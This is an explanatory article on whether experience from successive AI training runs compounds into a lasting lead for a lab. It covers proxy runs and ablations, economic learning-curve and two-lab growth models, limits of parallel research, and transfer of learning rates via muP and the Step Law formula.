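# Learning across successive AI training runs and whether it gives a lab a compounding advantage

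## What a training run is and what it can teach the next one

AI companies and research institutes train models one after another. OpenAI made GPT-4 and then GPT-4.5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V2 and then DeepSeek-V3. Each model comes from a training run, one continuous process that fits the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) to a body of data. A run produces a saved model, and the people who carry it out also learn something about which settings work, which data help and what tends to go wrong.

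If such lessons carry over and accumulate, a lab that trains and experiments more than its rivals would get better models out of the same hardware, and its lead could widen with every generation. Some practitioners are confident that this happens. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it built its small model SmolLM3, says that a team training one model a quarter will improve much faster than a team training one a year, and cites the Chinese teams behind Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. This claim is based on experience, not measurement. Teams with more money and chips can also afford to train more often, so those resources could explain the faster improvement instead.

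### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The loss is the model's average prediction error, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 10.

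Beam, a model from the company Reflection, shows how large a training run can be. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks, using 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic.

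*Midtraining* has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialized data such as code and mathematics. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used 15.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 1.9 trillion for midtraining. In post-training, developers train the model for the work it will do, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training favors whatever scored well. Post-training can also take a lot of compute. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, more chips than its pretraining used.

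Before training starts, the developers choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings the model does not learn. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each update. The developers also choose the data mixture. Beam's pretraining text was about 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and technical material and 5% web pages in other languages, with a small remainder.

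Developers measure a run's compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which puts Beam's pretraining at roughly 3 × 10^24. Loss falls with compute regularly enough that researchers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, and extrapolate from it. Reflection's scaling law has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is a negative number that sets how quickly loss falls, and c is a floor that no amount of compute would get below. Other scaling laws take model size and data as separate inputs. The best known, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work, implies that a fixed training budget achieves the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers now train far beyond that point because they will accept a more expensive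 training run to get a model that is cheaper to use. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

### Measuring an improvement in compute

Researchers can use a scaling law to express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some loss and the new method needs half that, the gain is 2.

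*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual calculation. Researchers train one model with compute C without the improvement and another with the same compute and the improvement, and record how well each performs. In practice, they then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the improved model, rather than training the old method repeatedly until it does. Finally, they divide C′ by C.

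Suppose the old method follows the curve L = 1.7 + 1/C^0.1, with C in multiples of some reference run. At C = 1 the loss is 2.70. A new method, given the same compute, reaches 2.65. The old method would reach 2.65 when 1/C^0.1 equals 0.95, which is at C = (1/0.95)^10, or about 1.67. So a fall in loss of less than 2% is worth about two-thirds more compute. Small measurement errors also have a large effect, since mismeasuring the new method's loss by 0.005 would change the 1.67 estimate by about 5%.

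The size of a gain also depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. The gain may also vary with the scale of training, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C.

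### One development cycle

Work on a new model usually starts from an old one. Hugging Face advises starting from a proven design, and notes that Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, while the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3. The team then looks for improvements by running ablations, experiments that alter or remove one component and measure the effect. Most of these are proxy runs, which are small training runs meant to predict what will work in a larger one. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, the standard proxy had 1 billion parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs. The engineers changed one thing at a time so they could tell which change caused an improvement.

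The evidence from a proxy run can be thin. The *K2-Horizon* team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens for its largest model, close to what DeepSeek had used for a run of similar length. The team compared a scaled-down version of that batch with one half as large on three small models. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 3 to 5%. On text held out of training, it lowered the loss by only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models and raised it by 0.1% for the third. Based on these results, the team halved the batch for a run of 15 trillion tokens.

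Repeating the test at several model sizes can help guard against being misled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The target model had 23 billion active parameters. Reflection's engineers fitted a scaling law to the existing recipe on this ladder and computed the compute-equivalent gain of each proposed change, which they call its compute efficiency. They kept a change if the gain held up across model sizes and the change did not harm stability or later test scores. They treated anything within 5% as noise. Results from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters were of little use. One change that passed was replacing a widely used public classifier, a small program that scores web pages for quality, with a new one. This gave a gain of 1.35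 on general web text, averaged over the ladder.

Small runs can also mislead because they are short. Beam's final run went through its code data 2.3 times on average, but a small trial draws so few tokens that it would never repeat any, which would make scarce data look plentiful. Reflection's engineers corrected for this by shrinking the available data in proportion to each trial. From time to time, they trained the next tier up with all the accepted changes combined and made that the new baseline if the result matched the projection. At the largest labs, the last trial runs are themselves large. In a talk excerpted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI staff member recalled that the company did "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5.

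The final run produces the model a lab releases or uses. By this stage the plan is mostly fixed, and the team watches the loss and deals with problems. The *K2-Horizon* engineers rewound the pretraining of their largest model to an earlier saved state 40 times, mostly after sudden spikes in the loss. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of a fault that the ablations had not exposed.

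After a final run, the team can study the logs to see what happened at full scale, but it usually has no control run. *K2-Horizon* compares the new models' loss spikes with those of the developers' previous model, K2-V2. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training, against only 52% in the most similar new model. The developers suspect this is because they held the learning rate constant this time, whereas they had lowered it gradually in K2-V2. That is a reasonable guess, but the two runs also differed in data and length, and nobody will repeat a 22-trillion-token run to test it.

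Labs learn most of what they know about training from models they will never release, because the largest runs are too expensive to repeat often. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Pretraining teams get only a few big runs a year in which to include their improvements, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. They can run many more small experiments. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while its more than 100 ablations took 115,200 in total, or about 0.4% of the main run each on average. The restart and debugging took another 46,080. Post-training experiments also mostly use smaller models. For Tülu 3, an open post-training project built on Meta's Llama models,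 about 80% of experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version, 19% used the 70-billion version, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. Across a whole company, experiments can cost far more than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up a minority of research compute spending at the three firms they examined.

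### What passes from one run to the next

Part of what a lab carries from one training run to the next is knowledge of which settings and methods worked and which didn't. The *K2-Horizon* team chose learning rates with a method they had developed for K2-V2, which lowers the rate in proportion to the square root of model size, and extended it to mixture-of-experts models. They had also learned from K2-V2 that splitting a model's layers across devices wasted more time than the memory savings were worth, so they left that option out of their software. Hugging Face's engineers had struggled at the end of SmolLM2's pretraining to make it handle long documents, and they designed SmolLM3 for long documents from the start.

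Training software, monitoring tools and tests also carry over from one run to the next. The K2 team extended the program that had handled K2-V2's midtraining to handle pretraining as well, and modeled their automatic loss monitor on the old one. Inherited tools still need adjusting. The monitor, for example, reacts to fixed loss values, which engineers must reset when a new run's loss settles in a different range.

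Data is the most tangible thing one training run passes on to the next. A cleaned and sorted corpus is still useful after the model it was made for is out of date, and so is synthetic text, which models write for other models to train on. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus are synthetic, and the team has published the corpus and the programs that produced it.

Finally, a lab can reuse the weights (the parameters) of an old model to start a new one, but the advantage this gives can fade. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, converted it into a mixture of experts, and continued training it alongside an identically designed model trained from scratch. The converted model led at first, but the new one caught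 up after roughly 500 billion tokens and was ahead at about 600 billion. The converted model also had to keep the original model's design, which lacked a normalization step and so made training less stable. Reusing weights makes sense for short continuations and for post-training, where it is routine, but a lab that wants a new architecture at a new size has to abandon the old weights. The case for a lasting advantage therefore rests mainly on knowledge, tools and data.

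### Four conditions for a compounding advantage

Suppose two labs have equal hardware, but in each generation of models one finds improvements with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 and the other finds improvements with a gain of 1.3. The first lab is ahead by a factor of 1.15 after one generation and 1.77 after four. A lead grows like this only if four conditions hold.

Lessons from small runs have to transfer to larger ones. Hugging Face has found that a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a big one, while a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. The best choice can also change with scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection's engineers divided English web text into twenty grades of quality. Their smallest trial models did best on the top three grades, and their largest did best on the top six. They chose the top nine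 for the final run, though they had not tested how many grades worked best at that model size.

The gains also have to persist when the changes are combined. Three independent improvements that each give a gain of a factor of 1.2 would together give a factor of 1.73, since gains multiply. But two changes may interfere with each other, or they may fix the same problem, so that the second adds little. Reflection bundled its changes partly to find such interactions early.

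A lab's advantage compounds only if more experimentation brings more gains, and practitioners' impressions differ on whether it does. Hugging Face's view is that frequent training makes a team improve faster, but gains diminished in the Tülu 3 project. Its developers evaluated about 1,000 saved models, and Interconnects reports that scores over time followed a roughly logarithmic curve, rising fast at first and then leveling off. On such a curve, each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the experiments that the last one took. However, part of the flattening came from the choice of tests, and a single project is weak evidence of what happens when a team starts afresh on a new model.

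For the advantage to compound, competitors must also not learn the same lessons soon after. Denain and Wu write that competitors can learn from publications and rumors, by training on a leading model's outputs, by working backwards from its behavior, or simply by finding out that something is possible. The K2 team, for example, took its first guess at a batch size directly from DeepSeek's published figures. But copying doesn't necessarily favor the labs that are behind. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of compute also read papers from labs with little compute and hire their researchers.

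## Economic models of when learning produces a growing lead

If one lab learns faster than another, its lead may be bounded or growing. A bounded lead widens and then levels off, leaving the lab, say, three times as efficient as its rival. A growing lead keeps widening as long as both labs keep learning. Economists have modeled which conditions produce each result, starting with models of learning in factories.

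### Learning curves in factories

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, published evidence that each airplane takes less labor to build as a factory builds more of them. Engineers drew from his work the rule that labor per plane falls by 20% with every doubling of the number built, so the eighth plane takes 80% of the labor of the fourth. The formula is L = aN^(−b), where N is the number built so far, L is the labor for the latest plane, a is the labor for the first one, and b is about 0.32. The rule became known as the learning curve, though Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call it that.

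*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) turned the idea into a theory of economic growth. Economists often projected productivity as a trend over time, which Arrow called "basically a confession of ignorance." Arrow instead made productivity depend on experience, measured by cumulative investment. One motivating case was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

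A learning curve doesn't produce a growing lead by itself. Suppose one firm has always built ten times as many planes as its rival. The rival then needs 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times as much labor per plane. If both firms keep producing at that ten-to-one ratio, the gaps in experience and in labor per plane stay the same in relative terms.

It is also hard to know how much of a learning curve comes from experience. Producing more can lower costs, but lower costs also lead to lower prices and more sales, which increases production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided this problem by studying American military production in World War II, when the needs of the war largely determined demand. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have happened anyway. Experience also doesn't lower costs automatically. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in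 Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the learning curve in chip factories to deliberate efforts to raise yields (the share of chips that work), and finds that some of the knowledge is lost when a new process moves from the site that developed it to another.

Competitors learn from each other too. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this with quarterly shipments from 32 makers of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share. Costs fell by about 20% on average for each doubling of experience. They defined a firm's experience as its own total output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The fraction that fitted best was about 0.3, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival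 making one. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

This gives the largest producer only a small advantage, because its rivals together make far more chips than it does. If one firm has made 10% of the world's chips and another has made 1%, the smaller firm's costs would be 2.1 times as high without spillovers. With spillovers of 0.3, the larger firm's experience is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37 of world output and the smaller firm's is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.31, so the smaller firm's costs are only 6% higher.

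Irwin and Klenow also tested whether experience with one generation of chips lowered the cost of the next. That experience made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven new firms successfully entered the market and five left. AI labs may carry over more than chipmakers did, since a new model can reuse much of the old one's software and data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fast learning within one product gives a firm a head start on the next.

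### Firms also forget

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labor used to build each of the 250 L-1011 airliners Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. The hours needed per plane had fallen to about a sixth of the first plane's total by the 112th plane, but then rose again. An ordinary learning curve fits the first half of the data well but not the second.

Benkard got a close fit to both halves by assuming that experience fades by about 4% a month, so that only 61% of it survives a year. He also improved the fit by assuming that experience with one version of the plane was only partly useful for another. The estimates imply that about 70% of production tasks overlapped between the two main versions. Staff turnover probably caused the forgetting. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid off workers in slumps and then had to train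 new ones. Under union seniority rules, a single opening could also move as many as ten people into different jobs.

Forgetting limits how much experience a firm can build up. If a firm makes the same number of planes every month and loses 4% of its experience each month, its experience levels off at the equivalent of 25 months' output, however long it has been in business. After five years, less than a tenth of a head start remains. AI labs probably forget more slowly because they keep their code, data and logs. But much of the judgment about what to try next is in people's heads, and a lab loses it when those people leave.

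### A model of two labs

In a factory, the product stays much the same while the firm gets better at making it. In research, the easy discoveries tend to come first. A standard model, which Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the Jones model, includes this effect. For a single AI lab, it can be written as:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the lab's efficiency. A lab with A = 2 needs half as much compute as a lab with A = 1 to reach the same performance. E is the lab's experiment compute, meaning all research compute not used for final runs, and k is a constant. λ is the returns to more experiments. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many experiments if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

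Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · E^λ / A^β. With β = 1, a lab that has become twice as efficient improves at half its former percentage rate unless it experiments more. If λ = 0.5, it needs four times the experiment compute to maintain its former rate. A lab with a fixed amount of experiment compute therefore keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly notes that, in models of this kind, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. If experiment compute itself grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λg/β, a formula that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives for technology in general.

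Now suppose two labs start out equally efficient, but one always has ten times the experiment compute of the other. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 1, values chosen only for illustration. At first the larger lab improves 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. But it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which slows it down. Once it is about 3.2 times as efficient as the smaller lab, both improve at the same percentage rate. In general, the efficiency ratio levels off at 10^(λ/β).

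This assumes that an experiment costs the same however efficient the lab becomes. In practice, a method that halves the compute needed for a final run may also halve the compute needed for a trial run. If it does, the lab's effective experiment compute is E·A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β+λ) · E^λ

The leader's greater efficiency now lets it run more experiments, which make it even more efficient. This partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as if β had fallen to β − λ. The ratio tends to 10^(λ/(β−λ)), which is 10 in this example. If λ equals β, the two effects cancel completely, and each lab's efficiency grows at a constant rate for a given amount of compute. The larger lab's rate is always higher, so the ratio grows without limit.

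The table shows how the larger lab's lead develops as the smaller lab improves.

| Improvement by the smaller lab | Lead when experiments don't get cheaper (λ = 0.5, β = 1) | Lead when they do (λ = 0.5, β = 1) | Lead when they do (λ = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 6.1 | 145 |
| 100 times | 3.1 | 8.7 | about 21,000 |
| Long run | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

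A bounded lead can look like a growing one for years. When experiments get cheaper and the lead's limit is 10, the lead is still only 8.7 after the smaller lab has improved a hundredfold, which would take more than four years at a threefold improvement each year. A lab's steady gains over its rival across a few generations of models therefore wouldn't show that its lead will keep growing.

If λ is greater than β, efficiency in the model reaches infinity in finite time, and the larger lab gets there first. This is the mathematical form of what Ho and Whitfill call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research keep making better AI systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They study the speed of AI progress as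 a whole, but the answer depends on the same comparison of λ with β.

Efficiency can't grow forever. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps software efficiency, partly because computer scientists have proved that some standard algorithms can't be made fundamentally faster. As a leader approaches such a cap, its progress slows and the labs behind it catch up. So "no limit" means that the lead grows until something outside the equation stops it.

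Experiments also may not get cheaper in step with efficiency. Labs use better methods to train stronger models as well as to save money, and trial runs have to grow with the final run to predict it. Reflection's engineers, for example, learned little about Beam from their smallest trial models. A lab whose final runs keep growing may have to spend much of its savings on larger experiments.

Other kinds of feedback could make up for this. A more capable AI system may be better at choosing which experiments to run, which would get more progress out of the same compute. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill in AI systems and compares them with human experts. When its estimate of how fast the skill improves was used in a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better choices alone made progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. Revising one parameter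 caused this change, so the forecasts depend heavily on how accurate such estimates are.

Money can also feed back into research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which higher output pays for more research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and money outweighs diminishing returns. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale between two labs. If the leader's better models bring in more revenue and it spends that revenue on chips, its tenfold advantage in experiment compute will grow, and so will the limit on its lead.

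### A follower who copies

Now suppose each lab also learns from the other's experiments, which count 0.3 times as much as its own, the rate Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. If the smaller lab has one unit of experiment compute and the larger has ten, their effective totals are 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 and 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3. The larger lab's advantage falls from 10 times to 2.6 times, and with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 its lead tends to 1.6 instead of 3.2.

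In the extreme case, a follower does no useful research of its own but copies everything the leader learns after a fixed delay. With a seven-month delay, the follower is as efficient today as the leader was seven months ago. If the leader's efficiency triples every year, the leader is then 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as efficient as the follower. With a four-month delay, it is about 1.4 times as efficient. Neither ratio grows, no matter how much more the leader experiments, as long as the delay and the rate of progress stay the same.

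If progress speeds up, a leader's advantage in compute terms could grow even if its lead in time does not. At tenfold growth a year, a seven-month lead amounts to a factor of 3.8.

The result also depends on the follower copying everything. Suppose a fifth of the leader's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, never leaks. The follower then improves by 3^0.8, or 2.4 times, a year while the leader improves by three times. On top of the gap from the delay, the leader gains another 25% each year, which compounds to a factor of three after five years. The follower can stop this only by discovering the missing fifth itself. In the long run, a small amount of knowledge that stays secret can matter more than a large amount that takes a few months to spread.

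### Why experiments in parallel can't replace experiments in sequence

A lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once, but it still has to wait for the results. Suppose a project takes ten rounds of experiments, and engineers need the results of each round to design the next. If a round takes a week, the project takes ten weeks, however many chips the lab has. Extra chips let the lab try more options in each round.

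Each additional option a lab tries tends to help less than the one before. Suppose a lab is comparing designs for a component and can use only one, and the value of the designs follows a bell curve. The best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Ten times as many experiments therefore make the improvement about 1.6 times as large, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. Going from a hundred designs to a thousand corresponds to a λ of only 0.1. If the lab could instead run its experiments one after another, with each improvement building on the last, ten experiments could bring ten improvements.

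This is a problem for the model above, which treats λ as a constant. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes this criticism of growth models in general. With a constant λ, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements over several rounds.

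Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. First, experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. Each update in a training run starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, so some calculations have to wait for others. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI agents may coordinate more easily than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share logs instantly, but there is still some limit to how many can usefully work together.

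Trammell therefore adds an input to the model, "parallelization technology," which covers the tools and methods for dividing up research and putting the results back together. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs. If the technology improves at least as fast as the inputs grow, the standard results still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, automated research still produces an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

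For two competing labs, this means that a large advantage in chips may help less than the constant-λ model predicts. Once a lab has more compute than it can usefully divide among experiments, it gains little from buying more and gains more from finishing each round sooner. This gives some support to Hugging Face's view that teams should train often, since each finished model gives them a round of feedback from a full-scale run. It also means that good tools for coordinating research could give a lab an advantage, at least until competitors have them too.

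### What nobody has measured well

In the two-lab model, the limit on a lead depends on λ/β, where λ measures the returns to experiments and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Historical trends can give a rough estimate of this ratio, because when efficiency and research inputs both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that productivity grows by 1.25% a year and the number of researchers by 4%. That gives a ratio of about 0.31, so a tenfold advantage in research inputs would produce only about a twofold lead.

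Ho and Whitfill's figures for AI give a much higher ratio. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, and assume that efficiency tripled every year. These figures imply a λ/β of about 0.96, so in the two-lab model, a lab with ten times the compute and staff would end up about nine times as efficient. Counting OpenAI's efficiency gains as extra experiment compute would lower the ratio to about 0.58, but the predicted lead would still be about nine times, because efficiency gains would also let labs run more experiments, and this feedback would offset the lower ratio.

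That estimate shouldn't carry much weight, as Ho and Whitfill explain. The input figures leave out everything OpenAI learned from others. For instance, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs have, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise λ/β. But borrowed ideas weaken the case for one lab's growing lead, since OpenAI's competitors could borrow them too.

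The output figure is also weak. It is an average growth rate, so using it assumes steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped progress up. Ho and Whitfill also tried using the number of published papers as the input. This gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was so large that the true values could easily be below 1.

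Even a good estimate of the ratio wouldn't give separate values for λ and β. Progress that slows while research budgets grow could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that the extra researchers are repeating each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions this difficulty for the economy as a whole. There is also no good estimate of how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, according to an Epoch AI post quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Trammell writes that the parameter for how quickly research becomes easier to divide up has "barely been studied."

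Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. If everyone starts from the same code and has the same short deadline, ideas have little time to get harder to find, so differences in results mostly reflect λ. Measuring how progress slows under a fixed budget would then help estimate β. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how well methods that work in small runs carry over to large ones, and on how much software progress comes from better data.

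Trammell proposes a similar test of parallel research. Different-sized groups of AI agents would get the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that limit rises with better coordination tools. Fixing the time would help separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

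Small experiments like these take little compute, but their results may not hold for the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an improvement at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

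## Hyperparameters: tuning on small runs for use on large ones

Small experiments help a lab only if their results hold in large runs. Hyperparameters are a good way to test this, because researchers can train models of several sizes at several learning rates and see whether the same rate is best for all of them. Finding the best learning rate for a very large model by trial and error would take several runs as expensive as the final one, but copying the rate unchanged from a small model usually fails.

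### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A language model is a stack of layers, and its width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Most of the model's weights are in hidden matrices, where each output is a weighted sum of n inputs and n grows with the width. Training starts from random weights, so the terms in each sum mostly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of n. Software offsets this growth by making the initial weights smaller in wider models.

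Training updates tend to push a sum in the same direction, so their effects add up instead of canceling out. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the model's width. If each input is about 1 in size, an update at learning rate η can change the sum by up to nη at width n. With η = 0.003, that is 0.77 at width 256 but 12.3 at width 4,096, where the sum started at about 1.

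Lowering the learning rate for the whole model only partly solves the problem. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, doesn't need a lower rate, because each token just looks up its own entry and nothing adds up across the width. A rate low enough for the hidden matrices would make the embeddings learn too slowly. With the default settings in common software, which researchers call the standard parameterization, the best single rate is therefore a compromise that shifts as the model grows. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a small image classifier, whose best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest one performed very badly or failed to train.

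### Maximal update parameterization

The remedy in *Tensor Programs V* is maximal update parameterization, or muP. It gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule, chosen so that an update changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Developers tune a narrow model, then use the rules to convert its settings for a wider one. The table gives the rules for Adam when the width grows by a factor of m. The last column shows a learning rate of 0.003, tuned at width 256, converted to width 4,096 (m = 16).

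| Part of the model | Learning rate | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, biases, normalization weights | unchanged | unchanged | 0.003 |
| Hidden matrices | divided by m | divided by m | 0.00019 |
| Output layer | divided by m | divided by m² | 0.00019 |

The standard parameterization leaves all the learning rates unchanged and divides the output layer's initial variance by m instead of m². The attention mechanism scores how relevant one token is to another by taking the dot product of two lists of d numbers. muP also divides this score by d instead of the usual square root of d, because the two lists become correlated during training and the score then grows in proportion to d.

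Yang and colleagues tested muP on a translation model with 40 million parameters. They compared running 5 trials on the full model with running 64 trials on a version a quarter as wide, which took the same compute. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned the narrow model and 35.00 when they tuned the full one. Tuning the narrow model was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 against 33.62. When they copied the narrow model's settings to the full model without muP, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply instead of falling.

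### The GPT-3 test

They then applied muP to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proxy had the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, and about 40 million parameters. They trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs diverged. They trained the final model on 300 billion tokens.

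The search trained models with 40 million parameters, using 4 billion tokens in each of 350 runs and 16 billion in each of another 117. A run's compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search used about 7% as much compute as the final run. The new model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its test scores were comparable to those of the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

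Better tuning may not explain all of this improvement. The rerun mistakenly used an older way of representing word positions. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while the new model was trained in 32-bit because it kept diverging in 16-bit. And nobody trained the large model at other learning rates, so the test doesn't show that the transferred rate was the best one. The translation experiment is smaller, but it is better evidence that muP works.

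### Fitting a formula to many small runs

A rival method keeps the standard parameterization and predicts how the best settings will change with scale. Researchers train many small models, record the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and amount of data, and fit a power law. DeepSeek did this in its 2024 DeepSeek LLM paper, using total training compute C as the only input. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports DeepSeek's formulas as 0.3188 · C^(−0.125) for the learning rate and 0.292 · C^0.3271 for the batch size. Under these formulas, increasing compute tenfold lowers the learning rate by 25% and roughly doubles the batch size.

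The same compute can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot, so Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, used two inputs. N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and their "Step Law" is:

η = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B = 0.58 · D^0.571

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) suggests a reason why B, the batch size in tokens, depends on data but not on model size. The most useful batch size depends on how noisy the measured direction of improvement is, and this noise changes mainly as training proceeds.

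To fit and test the law, Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They held back one case, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and ran it with 120 combinations of settings. For this case, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. DeepSeek's formulas give about half that learning rate and a batch of 1.8 million tokens. Step Law's settings led to a loss 0.09% above the best Li and colleagues found, and DeepSeek's led to a loss 0.93% above it. On the illustrative loss curve used earlier to explain compute-equivalent gains, Step Law's error would waste about 2.5% of the training compute and DeepSeek's about 22%.

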